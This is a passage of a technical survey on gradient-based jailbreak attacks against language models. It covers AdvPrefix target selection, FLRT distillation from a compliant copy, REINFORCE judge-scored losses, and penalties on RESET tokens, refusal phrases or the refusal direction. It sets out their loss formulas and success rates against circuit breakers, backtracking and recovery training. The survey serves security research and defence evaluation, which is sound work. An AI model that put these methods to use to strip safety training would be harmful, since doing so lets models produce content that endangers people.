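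Their method, AdvPrefix, has models without refusal training write answers to the request and cuts these into candidate openings of different lengths. The target model influences the choice of words during generation, which keeps the wording fairly natural for it. Each candidate $t$ then gets a score of the form

$$20 \log a(t) + \log p(t \mid x, s_0)$$

where $a(t)$ is the share of answers judged harmful when the model continues from $t$, and $s_0$ is the suffix before optimization. The left-hand term measures how often harm follows the opening, and the right-hand term measures how easy the opening is to elicit. Longer candidates tend to do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

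The weight of 20 strongly favours how often an opening leads to harm over how easy it is to elicit. Taken literally, an opening that leads to harm twice as often scores higher even if the model is a million times less likely to produce it. Zhu and colleagues tuned this weight on a validation set and note that a stronger optimizer could allow even less weight on ease of elicitation.

The attack can use the best candidate alone or several at once. With several, the loss is

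$$-\log \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid x, s)$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen targets. The model then needs to be likely to produce any one of them, so the optimizer can pursue whichever is easiest.

The table shows GCG's success rates with the usual affirmative target and with several selected targets. Each cell gives the result for a 20-token suffix, then for a 40-token suffix.

| Model | Affirmative target | Selected targets |
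|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0%, 26.1% | 26.0%, 37.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.8%, 16.4% | 54.0%, 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.8%, 16.5% | 60.0%, 61.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 11.2%, 9.5% | 40.0%, 53.3% |

On the three newer models, a longer suffix hardly raised the success rate with the affirmative target, even though it lowered the loss. With selected targets, it raised the success rate substantially on Llama-3 and Gemma-2. When the researchers optimized the whole prompt instead of a suffix, the success rate on Llama-3 was 14.1% with the affirmative target and 79.5% with a selected one.

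The failures on Llama-3 changed in a way that fits the explanation. With 40-token suffixes, incomplete answers fell from 21.8% to 2.0%, direct refusals from 37.3% to 14.0%, and off-task answers from 24.5% to 14.0%. Making the target easier to elicit was apparently not enough by itself. Changing only "Sure, here is" to "Here is" lowered the final loss on Llama-3, but the success rate stayed the same or improved slightly.

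Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select targets and to grade the final answers, which could favour openings that this judge happens to rate highly. However, improvements in the whole-prompt setting were similar under three other judges. With HarmBench's judge, the rise on Llama-3 was from 27.8% to 82.2%.

The implications for recovery training are less clear. Zhu and colleagues suspect that newer models learned to correct themselves after the standard affirmative openings but did not generalize to others, though they had no information about the models' training to confirm this. They did not test a model known to have had recovery training. Such models are trained on varied harmful prefixes taken from real answers, so a content-bearing opening should be closer to their training data.

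Recovery training would also make it harder to select a target. AdvPrefix estimates $a(t)$ from 25 sampled continuations. On Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama-2, 20-token prefills succeeded only 3.4% of the time. If every candidate had that success rate, about two in five would produce no harmful continuation in 25 samples, and much of the ranking would be noise. The attack could still work if a few candidates were much better than average, but it would need more samples to find them.

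### Targets taken from the model's own answers

AdvPrefix fixes its targets before the search begins, although each change to the suffix changes which openings are likely. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses a new target in every round. The attack samples at least 30 answers to the request with the current suffix and scores them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal. The first 20 tokens of the best answer that is harmful enough become the next target. The attack optimizes the suffix toward that target for up to ten steps, then samples again. It draws more samples when no answer is harmful enough and lengthens the suffix when progress stalls.

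This directly reduces the part of the loss due to wording, because the model has just produced the target itself. The full answer was also harmful, so the model has at least once continued from that opening without recovering. But because the target is cut to 20 tokens, the loss covers few later positions.

With 300 optimization steps per attack, the method averaged a 98.8% attack success rate over four models on AdvBench requests, compared with 29.0% for AdvPrefix and 25.5% for GCG. On Llama-3, AdvPrefix did worse than plain GCG, at 25% against 42%. These results suggest that the benefit of selected targets depends on the set-up. They do not refute the result of Zhu and colleagues, who ran 1,000 steps and used a different judge.

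The comparison does not isolate the effect of changing targets, since the new attack also changes the suffix length and the search schedule. COLD-Attack, an older method with a similar optimizer, averaged 47.0%, so the optimizer alone does not explain the result. The success criterion would also pass an answer with no harmful content if it had perfect marks on the other four measures, because harmfulness contributes at most 0.4 to a score that needs to reach 0.6.

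Xiu and colleagues report that, with no limit on rounds, the attack succeeded on every request for 40 open-weight models. GPT-OSS-20B needed the most rounds, 65 on average. The researchers tested the models as released, without adding recovery training. Against a model that nearly always recovers, the attack would first have to find a harmful answer among at most 100 samples per round.

### Content-bearing targets against circuit breakers

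The closest test against a defence that acts mid-answer is in a 2024 post by Confirm Labs, Thompson and Sklar's research group. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* points out that the attacks in the original circuit-breaker evaluation all optimized for openings that agree to help. Confirm Labs instead used a target that starts the answer itself, like "1. Gather the materials for X", and called the defended model "moderately vulnerable" to this change.

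The evidence is thin. A commenter on the post objected that Confirm Labs had chosen the target on a single request and evaluated it only on that request. Confirm Labs replied that this was the fourth target it had tried, and that it called the vulnerability moderate because it had found a working one so quickly. One success shows that the defence can fail, but it gives no attack success rate and little evidence of how much harder the defence makes an attack. The commenter cared mainly about that extra effort, and considered even a fourfold increase in runs per success a strong result for circuit breakers.

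The same reader argued that defenders could train on such targets too, and that this was an obvious patch because another model can write plausible openings with little effort. Confirm Labs doubted that it would be easy, because the space of possible openings is large and it had seen no model come close to resisting all of them. The reader then clarified that they meant only that the patch is natural, not that it is known to generalize.

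Recovery training already applies part of this patch, since its harmful prefixes contain the substance of an answer, not just an agreement to help. Zhu and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning models on the openings that AdvPrefix selects. An attacker could then rerun the selection on the retrained model, so a fair test of the patch would need to include openings selected after training.

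## Losses over the whole harmful continuation

A longer target string penalizes recovery at more positions, but it also forces the model to use particular words there. Two attacks reduce this problem by changing the loss. FLRT compares the attacked model's predictions with those of a copy that no longer refuses, while REINFORCE uses a judge to score answers that the model generates during the attack. Both losses extend well past an affirmative opening, but neither covers a complete long answer.

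### Matching a copy that complies

Thompson and Sklar first fine-tune a copy of the attacked model on 2,500 harmful examples, which removes most of its refusals. They give the copy the plain request and have it write the first $K$ tokens of an answer, $t_1, \dots, t_K$. The optimizer searches for text $s$ to add to the request so that the original model predicts those tokens much as the copy does.

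The first $F$ tokens get an ordinary forcing loss, which raises the probability of the exact words. $F$ is small, at six tokens in the main experiments and one in some others. From there to token $K$, the loss is a form of distillation, a technique for making one model reproduce another's predictions:

$$\frac{1}{K-F}\sum_{i=F+1}^{K}\;\sum_{v} -\,p_c(v \mid x, t_{<i})\,\log p(v \mid x, s, t_{<i})$$

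Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $p_c$ is the copy's prediction and $p$ is the attacked model's. Only the attacked model sees $s$.

Suppose the copy is equally likely to continue with "Gather" or "Collect", and the choice makes no difference to the attacker. If the target string contains "Gather", the optimizer pushes that word's probability towards 1. The distillation loss is already at its minimum when the attacked model also splits its probability evenly, so the optimizer doesn't push the model towards either word.

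Recovery still raises the loss. If the copy never starts a refusal, and the attacked model starts one with probability $q_i$ but otherwise predicts $w_i(v)$, the loss at position $i$ is

$$-\log(1-q_i) \;+\; \sum_v -\,p_c(v)\log w_i(v)$$

The left-hand term is the same recovery penalty as in the loss for a target string. The right-hand term penalizes departures from the copy's range of likely words, rather than from one exact wording.

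The formula printed in the paper has the two models in the opposite order. Taken literally, it would penalize a small chance of recovery over ten times as heavily as the order used here when the copy assigns a refusal a probability of one in a million. However, Thompson and Sklar describe their loss as the KL divergence plus an offset, and that offset is a constant that the optimizer can ignore only in the order used here.

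Clamping each position's loss at $-\ln 0.6$ in the distillation term affects recovery unevenly. The loss can never fall below the copy's uncertainty, so the clamp may never apply where the copy has several plausible next words, and the recovery penalty then remains in full. If the copy gives almost all its probability to one word, the attacked model can keep up to a 40% chance of recovering without increasing the loss.

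A variant compares the two models' internal activations instead of their predictions, minimizing the squared distance between activations at layer 20 as both models process the same answer tokens. For this variant, Thompson and Sklar fine-tune the copy only up to layer 4, so the later layers are identical in both models. Matching activations at layer 20 should therefore lead to similar predictions, though not identical ones, because the remaining layers can also draw on the added text. This is a natural way to attack circuit breakers, which also act on internal representations.

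Anyone able to build the compliant copy already has a model that answers harmful requests. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Confirm Labs agreed that fine-tuning is enough for someone who only wants harmful output from an open-weight model. The finished attack is a prompt that works on the original model without changes to its weights or activations, which makes it useful for testing how well that model's safety training holds up.

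### What distillation achieved

On the 520 AdvBench requests, FLRT's attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 96.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 93.5% for Llama-3-8B, 95.4% for Phi-3-mini and 99.4% for Vicuna-7B. Llama-2 and Phi-3 are the two models Thompson and Sklar had found prone to reversal after a forced opening. Each attack on the larger models took 1,400 steps, or about 15 minutes on one H100 GPU, and cost less than a dollar.

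FLRT's results may not come from its distillation loss alone, because it also uses a new optimizer. The optimizer can insert and delete tokens, place text before the request as well as after it, and lengthen the attack as it runs. Thompson and Sklar found that longer attacks reached lower losses. They did not report results for the same optimizer with an ordinary affirmative target, so it is unclear how much the distillation loss contributed.

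The attack also seems to depend heavily on access to the target model's weights. Thompson and Sklar optimized one universal prompt on ten requests against Llama-2, Phi-3 and Vicuna together, using a separate compliant copy of each. The prompt worked on about 90% of new requests for all three models, but on only 3% for Llama-3-8B, which they had not included in the optimization. The rate was 69% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 12% and 15% for versions of GPT-4.

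The summary of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the activation-based attack easily broke the model defended with circuit breakers, even when the attack text also had to be fluent. It rates the vulnerability to this attack as "high", compared with "moderate" for attacks using content-bearing target strings, but gives no figures.

Distillation still compares predictions only along one continuation written in advance, and the examples in the paper are a few dozen tokens long. The loss therefore doesn't measure a recovery that comes after token $K$, or one that comes after the model has departed early from the text.

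### Scoring the model's own answers

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, removed the fixed continuation. Their objective is the average score that a judge would give to the answers the model produces under the attack:

$$J(s) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, s)\,R(y)$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $y$, and $R(y)$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for how harmful $y$ is as an answer to the original request. If the judge is well calibrated, $J(s)$ is the probability of a harmful answer.

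The sum has too many terms to compute directly, but the suffix affects $J$ only by changing how likely each answer is, since the score of a given answer stays the same. The gradient with respect to the suffix is therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y \mid x, s)$$

The gradient of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers:

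$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, s)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

The attacker can estimate an average by sampling, using the policy-gradient estimate from REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm published in 1992. Reinforcement learning ordinarily uses this gradient to update the model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the search changes the prompt. The attacker does not need to differentiate through the judge.

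With only a few samples, the estimate is noisy. A standard remedy is to compare each answer's score with the average score of the others. For $K$ sampled answers, where $K$ now counts answers instead of tokens, this gives

$$\nabla J \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x, s)$$

on average. Subtracting the other scores does not bias the estimate when the samples are independent. All the probabilities must add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and multiplying them by a number that doesn't depend on $y_i$ changes nothing on average.

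The formula makes better-than-average answers more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. If all the answers scored the same, every weight would be zero and the search would have no direction. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by including an extra score of 0.1 in the comparison, as if from one more answer. The loss then steers the search away from the sampled answers when all are harmless and towards them when all are harmful.

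### How sampled answers enter the search

Independent samples would be inefficient at the start, because an aligned model almost never gives a harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues instead use up to four chosen answers at each step:

- a seed, usually the affirmative target, which the model extends to 128 tokens by always picking its most likely next token;
- an answer drawn at random at a fairly low temperature, which favours likely tokens;
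- the greedy answer, made entirely of the model's most likely next tokens;
- a harmful answer saved from earlier in the attack, once there is one.

This makes the estimate biased, and Geisler and colleagues leave the bias uncorrected because the simpler version worked well.

At each step, the attack generates and scores these answers and proposes new suffixes as GCG does. It then holds the answers and their weights fixed, computes how likely each proposed suffix makes those answers, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It leaves the random answer out of this final choice because a single unusual sample could send the search in the wrong direction.

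The next step generates new answers under the new suffix, so the objective changes along with the model's behaviour. In an attack on Llama-3-8B that the paper describes in detail, the random answer became harmful at step 7, and the attack saved it as an example to move towards. The greedy answer became harmful at step 17. The affirmative target had been getting more likely, but it then started to become less likely, because the search had found a different way to produce a harmful answer.

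Xiu and colleagues also sample new answers during their attack, but they turn the best one into a 20-token target string. Here, the loss depends on each whole sampled answer, up to 128 tokens, including answers the attacker doesn't want.

### Why recovery lowers the score

Consider three answers to the placeholder request "Tell me how to do X":

| Answer | Judge's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starts harmfully and continues to the end | 1 | +1 |
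| Starts with the same words, then refuses | 0 | −0.5 |
| Refuses at once | 0 | −0.5 |

The weights come from the leave-one-out formula, without the extra 0.1. If the shared opening is the affirmative target, the standard GCG loss counts both of the top two answers as complete successes. Under REINFORCE, their shared opening gets a combined weight of +0.5, so the search still makes it more likely. Where the answers diverge, the harmful continuation has a weight of +1 and the recovery a weight of −0.5, so the search makes the recovery less likely.

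Geisler and colleagues strengthen this effect by calculating weights separately for each token. When two answers begin with the same tokens, those tokens receive the higher of the two answers' scores. In the example, this rule doubles the combined weight on the shared opening and leaves the weights after the split unchanged. They introduced it partly for models that sometimes refuse late in an answer, the behaviour that recovery training teaches.

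A judge can also reward answers that a fixed target would miss. Geisler and colleagues found that some models refused in their first few sentences and then gave the harmful answer. An affirmative target makes such an opening unlikely, even though the full answer might satisfy the attacker.

The practical version of the attack is less sensitive to late recoveries than the formula suggests. It scores at most the first 128 tokens, so a later recovery does not affect the search, and it gives the first token five times the weight of the last. When no answer is harmful yet, it compares proposed suffixes over only 40 tokens. It extends the comparison to 80 and then 128 tokens as the greedy answer becomes harmful at later checkpoints. On Llama-2, the success rate was 63% for the first 128 tokens but 56% for 512, so some apparent successes did not last, although a different verdict on the longer text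 could also explain part of the drop.

### Results on Llama-3 and circuit breakers

Geisler and colleagues tested the new objective on 200 HarmBench requests, keeping GCG's 20-token suffix and 500 steps. For answers of up to 512 tokens, replacing the affirmative target with the new objective raised the success rate from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B, from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B.

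The choice of seed mattered most for Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. The table compares the ordinary loss, which only makes the seed likely, with REINFORCE. AdvPrefix selects openings that tend to lead to harmful answers.

| Seed | Loss | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative target | Ordinary | 35% | 2% |
| Affirmative target | REINFORCE | 73% | 23% |
| AdvPrefix opening | Ordinary | 70% | 14% |
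| AdvPrefix opening | REINFORCE | 81% | 48% |
| Harmful answer from the undefended model | REINFORCE | Not tested | 50% (subset) |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 2% to 50%, but the two figures were measured on different sets of requests. The 50% covers only requests for which an earlier attack had obtained a harmful answer from the undefended Llama-3. That earlier attack may have been REINFORCE with the affirmative seed, which succeeded 73% of the time. If so, and if the new attack would have failed on all other requests, its success rate over all requests would be about 37%. The 48% with AdvPrefix openings is the better measure of the attack's strength.

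On undefended Llama-3, changing the opening improves the attack almost as much as changing the loss. Under circuit breakers, AdvPrefix openings alone succeed only 14% of the time, and adding REINFORCE more than triples that rate. This fits the idea that a loss over more of the answer matters most when the defence acts after the opening. But Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often stutters late in its answers, so some outputs the judge accepted may not be very useful to an attacker.

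### Cost, judges and noise

REINFORCE is slow because it generates new answers and scores long ones. An ordinary GCG step on Llama-3 took 1.3 seconds on an H100. A REINFORCE step took 2.6 seconds when the answers were short and harmless, but 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Comparing the proposed suffixes took 8.9 of those 13.2 seconds. In the runtime experiments, the average REINFORCE step took 9.4 times as long as an ordinary one. At that rate, 500 steps would take about an hour and 40 minutes per request, compared with 11 minutes for ordinary GCG.

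REINFORCE takes longer than plain GCG, but it had a higher success rate at most time budgets when Geisler and colleagues ran plain GCG for 5,000 steps on Llama-3. FLRT takes much less time, at 15 minutes per request, but that figure excludes training the compliant copy, and the two papers used different benchmarks and judges.

FLRT does not need a judge during the search, but its success depends on how good the compliant copy is, since a copy that gives vague answers would provide a poor target. REINFORCE optimizes the judge's score directly, so it can also find answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

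A second set of experiments suggests that this happens. Geisler and colleagues combined their objective with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts continuous mixtures of tokens before converting them into real ones. To save memory, they used a smaller judge during the attack than in the final evaluation. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the smaller judge counted 96% of attacks as successful at 128 tokens, while the final judge counted 70%. With an affirmative target, the two rates were closer, at 66% and 58%. The gap between judges was also wider with the new objective on the other four models, although by only one percentage point on Llama-2. The GCG experiments used the same judge to guide the attack and grade the results, so those success rates may be somewhat too high.

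FLRT's loss has no sampling noise because the continuation is fixed and the model's predictions can be computed exactly. Its optimizer compares the losses of tokens proposed by a language model instead of using gradients. REINFORCE estimates its gradient from very few answers, which makes the gradient noisy, and its losses are hard to compare between steps because the answers keep changing.

Noise in the gradient estimate seems to matter less than one might expect. In an ablation on Llama-3, Geisler and colleagues used the ordinary affirmative gradient to propose token swaps and REINFORCE only to choose among the resulting suffixes, and the attack still worked well. Even random swaps with the same selection step clearly beat plain GCG. Most of the benefit therefore comes from comparing suffixes with a better loss rather than from the gradient estimate.

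### What this implies for recovery training

Neither Thompson and Sklar nor Geisler and colleagues tested a model trained with safety recovery examples, DeRTa or backtracking. Later evaluations of such models have used the standard loss. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary GCG succeeded 1.6% of the time on Llama-2 trained with safety recovery examples, compared with 51.0% on the original model. That result does not show how the same model would do against a loss that penalizes recovery.

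The closest test is of a defence called DeepAlign. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones and had a model answer them. They then trained the model to move its internal states away from harmful answers and towards these safe ones, so that an answer that starts harmfully becomes harmless as it continues. A later version of the paper, retitled *Bleeding Pathways*, reports low success rates for FLRT against DeepAlign. But the defence's developers ran the attack themselves, and DeepAlign teaches the model to give a safe, relevant answer rather than return to a refusal.

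Given the circuit-breaker results, both losses would plausibly beat standard GCG against recovery training, but this is untested, and each could have a different problem. FLRT needs a fine-tuned copy of the target model that no longer recovers. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model still resisted almost half of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. FLRT uses 2,500, which may be enough, but if the copy still recovers sometimes, the distillation loss will optimize the attack to preserve some of that behaviour.

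REINFORCE needs a harmful answer to move towards. In the ablation on Llama-3, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with only the affirmative seed and a random answer, no better than plain GCG. Adding the model's extension of the seed and a saved harmful answer raised this to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. A model that nearly always recovers would rarely produce a harmful answer to save. Its extension of the seed would still help a little, because it would contain the recovery, and the loss would make that recovery less likely from the first step. But the model may then just refuse in different words. An attacker could get around this by taking a complete harmful answer from the same model before its recovery training and using it as the seed, as Geisler and colleagues did for circuit breakers.

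## Objectives that also suppress the recovery

An attack that scores whole answers discourages recovery only when a sampled answer contains one. An attacker who knows how a model recovers can instead add a loss term that penalizes the recovery directly. Backtracking makes this simple because the recovery it teaches always starts with the same token, RESET. Refusals in ordinary words can start in many ways, so attacks on other models penalize lists of phrases or the internal activity that leads to a refusal.

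### The adaptive attack on backtracking

Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. They compare backtracking to a safety classifier that runs again after every token, so the attacker has to keep RESET from appearing at every position. For a request $x$, a suffix $s$ and a target string $t$, their loss is

$$-\log p(t \mid x, s) \;+\; \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 5 + \log p(\text{RESET} \mid x, s, t_{<i})\big)$$

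The left-hand term is the ordinary GCG loss. The sum is a hinge penalty, which is zero at any position where the log-probability of RESET is below −5 and rises steadily above that. For example, a log-probability of −2, or a 13.5% chance of a reset, gives a penalty of 3. Once every position is below the threshold, the search can focus on the target, and Zhang and colleagues found that this made the optimization more efficient.

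The threshold corresponds to a probability of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. At that level, RESET practically never appears under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely token. Under sampling, a model with a 0.0067 chance of resetting at each token would reset within 300 tokens about 87% of the time. To reduce that figure to 10%, the attack would need a threshold of about −8. The penalty therefore suits an attacker who faces greedy decoding, but it is stricter than necessary even there, because a token with a 13.5% chance is usually not the most likely one.

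The penalty covers only positions inside the target, so the model can write the target, continue for a while and then reset. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed target was not enough for this reason, and they put the loss inside a loop:

1. Optimize the suffix with GCG.
2. Generate an answer with the new suffix.
3. If the answer does not start with the target, go back to optimizing.
4. If it starts with the target but resets later, make everything before the reset the new target, and go back to optimizing.
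5. If it starts with the target and finishes without a reset, stop.

Suppose the target is "Sure, here is how to do X", and the model writes this, adds a first step and resets. The new target includes the first step, so the penalty also covers those positions. The added words are easy to force because they come from the model itself. The search runs for up to an hour on one H100 GPU per request, roughly four times the compute of the default GCG attack.

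Two details could weaken the attack. The published formula gives no upper limit for the sum, so it is unclear whether the penalty includes the position right after the target. If it doesn't, the loop could extend the target up to a reset without penalizing that reset. The stopping rule also checks only for RESET, not for harm. If the model wrote the target and then refused without using RESET, the search would end and the attack would fail with compute left over.

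### Fewer resets without clearly more harm

The table gives attack success rates, with reset rates in brackets, for models that had only the supervised stage of backtracking training and for models that also had preference training.

| Training | Model | GCG | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | Llama-3-8B | 60.5% (4.0%) | 74.0% (1.5%) |
| Supervised only | Gemma-2-2B | 69.5% (2.0%) | 80.0% (1.5%) |
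| With preference training | Llama-3-8B | 16.5% (69.0%) | 21.0% (36.5%) |
| With preference training | Gemma-2-2B | 32.0% (53.0%) | 27.5% (34.5%) |

The attack left the supervised-only models with no protection. Under the same attack, comparison models without backtracking gave harmful answers to 68.0% of requests for Llama and 79.5% for Gemma. Suppressing resets can't explain most of the improvement over GCG on the supervised-only models, though. Llama reset in only 4.0% of answers under GCG, so eliminating every reset could have added at most 4 points, but the success rate rose by 13.5. The rest presumably came from the longer search or the growing target.

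On the preference-trained models, the adaptive attack did slightly better than GCG against Llama and slightly worse against Gemma. Zhang and colleagues ran GCG and AutoDAN on a random sample of 200 prompts but don't give the sample size for the adaptive attack. Its success and reset rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a sample of 200. If it was also run on 200 prompts, the adaptive attack succeeded on 42 with Llama, compared with 33 for GCG, and on 55 with Gemma, compared with 64 for GCG.

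These differences are within sampling error. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change is −3 to +12 percentage points on Llama and −13 to +4 on Gemma, so the data are compatible with a useful improvement, no improvement or some loss. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive if both attacks used the same prompts, but the paper reports only totals.

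The fall in reset rates is much too large to be chance. The adaptive attack roughly halved resets on Llama and cut them by about a third on Gemma, yet few of the answers that no longer reset were harmful. On Llama, 63.5% of answers had no reset, but only 21.0% of all answers counted as successes. So at least 42.5% of answers on Llama, and at least 38.0% on Gemma, had no reset and were not harmful. Zhang and colleagues don't describe these answers. The model may have refused from the start, gone off topic, or written the target and then declined without using RESET.

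Another of their experiments shows that preventing resets is not enough for an attack to succeed. They lowered the raw score of RESET by 20 before the model chose each token, which makes the token almost impossible to generate. On plain harmful requests, this only doubled the Llama model's 1.5% rate of unsafe answers. Without a suffix or a prefill, the model seldom begins a harmful answer that it would need to discard. An attack has to get the model to start a harmful answer and keep it from discarding that answer. The adaptive attack seems to have failed to start the answer about as often as it failed later.

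### Hard to optimize away, or poorly optimized

Zhang and colleagues conclude that backtracking is difficult to optimize away because it is sequential, and that a larger search budget makes little difference. There is a good argument for the first conclusion, since an attacker has to suppress RESET at every position of a long answer, and a single position with a high reset probability can ruin an otherwise successful attack. But a weak search would produce the same results, and several pieces of evidence suggest that the search was weak.

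AutoDAN, which nobody had adapted to backtracking, beat the adaptive attack on both preference-trained models. It succeeded on 37.0% of requests against Llama, compared with 21.0% for the adaptive attack, and on 60.0% against Gemma, compared with 27.5%. These gaps are well outside sampling error. On Gemma, AutoDAN also produced fewer resets (23.5%) than the adaptive attack (34.5%), which was designed to prevent them. Zhang and colleagues call this surprising and, as with GCG, suspect that unfamiliar prompts weaken the model's recovery.

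This shows that the adaptive attack came nowhere near the worst case for these models, which an adaptive attack is meant to estimate. It does not show that a better search would have found a better short suffix, since AutoDAN's prompts run to hundreds of tokens. The natural next experiment is to run AutoDAN's search with the reset penalty in its loss, but nobody has reported doing so.

Repeated sampling is almost as effective as the adaptive attack and needs no optimization. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each plain request at a temperature of 1, the preference-trained Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of requests, and Gemma to 39%. These figures come from the full set of 1,033 prompts and allow ten attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the attack results. Still, on Gemma, sampling ten answers succeeded on a larger share of requests than the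 attack did with an hour of GPU time per request.

The claim about search budget is also hard to assess. On models without backtracking, the adaptive attack is just GCG with more compute, and it raised the success rate from 62.5% to 73.0% on Llama and from 77.0% to 82.0% on Gemma, so the extra compute helped on this easier problem. On backtracking models, the attack had the same budget but a harder loss and a longer target. Zhang and colleagues report only one budget for the adaptive attack and no version without the penalty or without the loop, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

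Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that GCG often fails to find good suffixes even for its ordinary loss. They optimized one suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on every request. On Llama-2, 34% of the suffixes worked on the request they were optimized for, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all 50 requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

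Part of that gap comes from picking the best of 50 suffixes after seeing the results. But across models, a randomly chosen suffix also did better on average than the one optimized for the request, so the search doesn't always find the most effective suffix. Huang and colleagues attribute this to large random variation between runs, to some requests being better starting points than others, and possibly to a badly behaved loss. They recommend trying all available suffixes when testing a model. Zhang and colleagues had a suffix for every prompt in their sample and could have done this against backtracking with little extra effort.

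So the adaptive results are best read as a lower limit on how vulnerable these models are. Backtracking with preference training made a short suffix search much less successful than on the comparison models, where the same attack broke 73.0% and 82.0% of requests. It is unknown how well it would resist a stronger search designed with the same knowledge of the defence.

### Penalizing refusal phrases

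Models trained with safety recovery examples have no RESET token to suppress. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, penalize a list of common refusal phrases instead. They argue that refusals make a better target for a loss than harmful answers, because refusals are much more alike. For a list $R$ of phrases, the penalty is

$$\sum_{r \in R}\;\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j=1}^{|r|} -\log\big(1 - p_{i+j}(r_j)\big)$$

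where $p_{i+j}(r_j)$ is the probability of the phrase's $j$-th token at position $i+j$ of the response. The penalty slides each phrase along the response and charges for its tokens at every place where they could appear. Zhou and colleagues add it to an affirmative-target loss, with a weight that sets the balance between the two.

The form $-\log(1-q)$, known as an unlikelihood loss, keeps the penalty from dominating the search because it levels off at zero as $q$ approaches 0. Minimizing $\log q$ would be simpler, but $\log q$ falls without limit, so the optimizer could keep lowering the loss by making an already improbable refusal even less probable, without making progress on the target.

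The unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance that recovery starts at a given token, is also exactly the recovery penalty contained in the loss for a longer target string. Summed over all positions, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that recovery never starts. The hinge loss used against backtracking has no such interpretation. At a position with a 13.5% chance of a reset, the hinge loss is 3 and the unlikelihood loss is about 0.15. Over 300 positions with a 0.67% chance each, the hinge loss is zero and the unlikelihood loss totals about 2. The hinge loss is therefore better for reducing the risk at a few dangerous positions, but it can miss many small risks that add up, which the unlikelihood loss includes.

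This interpretation is only approximate for phrases. The formula penalizes each token of a phrase separately, and Zhou and colleagues' list includes "as an", whose words also occur in compliant answers. They also found that some models answered a harmful question in full and then added a disclaimer. Suppressing the disclaimer doesn't help the attacker but still uses some of the search effort. A model can also decline in words that aren't on the list.

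Zhou and colleagues optimized universal suffixes on AdvBench and graded the answers with HarmBench's judge. Their attack clearly beat GCG on Llama-2-7B, while both methods had success rates close to 100% on Vicuna and Mistral. It also beat GCG on all five other models tested. The success rate increased most on Llama-3.1-8B, from 40% with GCG to 61%, and least on Llama-3-8B, from 59% to 62%. On a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, it rose from 37% to 66% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 51% to 65% on Llama-3-8B. The penalty needs almost no extra compute, because the model calculates the probabilities of all tokens anyway, and average running time on Llama-2-7B increased by 0.77%.

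The attack also gives more weight to the first few tokens of the target, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain. As printed, the formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight, which only adds a constant to the loss and so would not affect the search. The implementation presumably weights the log-probabilities instead. Emphasizing the opening makes sense against shallow alignment but is the wrong priority for a model that recovers later.

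None of these models was trained with a published recovery method. DeRTa, which teaches the model to say "sorry" at any point in a harmful answer, would be the most natural one to test. An attacker could suppress that word the way Zhang and colleagues suppress RESET. The model might then refuse with its next most likely phrase, but no one has tested this.

### Suppressing refusal inside the model

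An attack that could suppress whatever makes the model refuse would not need a phrase list. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that chat models represent refusal largely along one direction in their activations. Subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones gives an estimate of that direction. Removing it from every activation stops most refusals but requires editing the activations while the model runs. A suffix with the same effect would work through the prompt alone.

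Huang and colleagues call their version IRIS. It minimizes

$$-(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid x, s) \;+\; \beta \sum_{h} (\hat r \cdot h)^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction and $h$ runs over the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. The penalty is zero when none of these activations has any component along the refusal direction. The target $y$ is the answer that the model itself gives when the researchers remove the direction by hand, so its wording is fairly natural for the model.

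On Llama-3 and 50 AdvBench requests, plain GCG succeeded 2% of the time, while IRIS with the same optimizer succeeded 58% of the time. The GCG figure is unusually low, partly because the tests included a safety system prompt. Most of the gain came from the penalty, since a version that kept the penalty but used an ordinary affirmative target reached 50%. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the success rate from 50% to 56%, so the balance between the terms had only a moderate effect.

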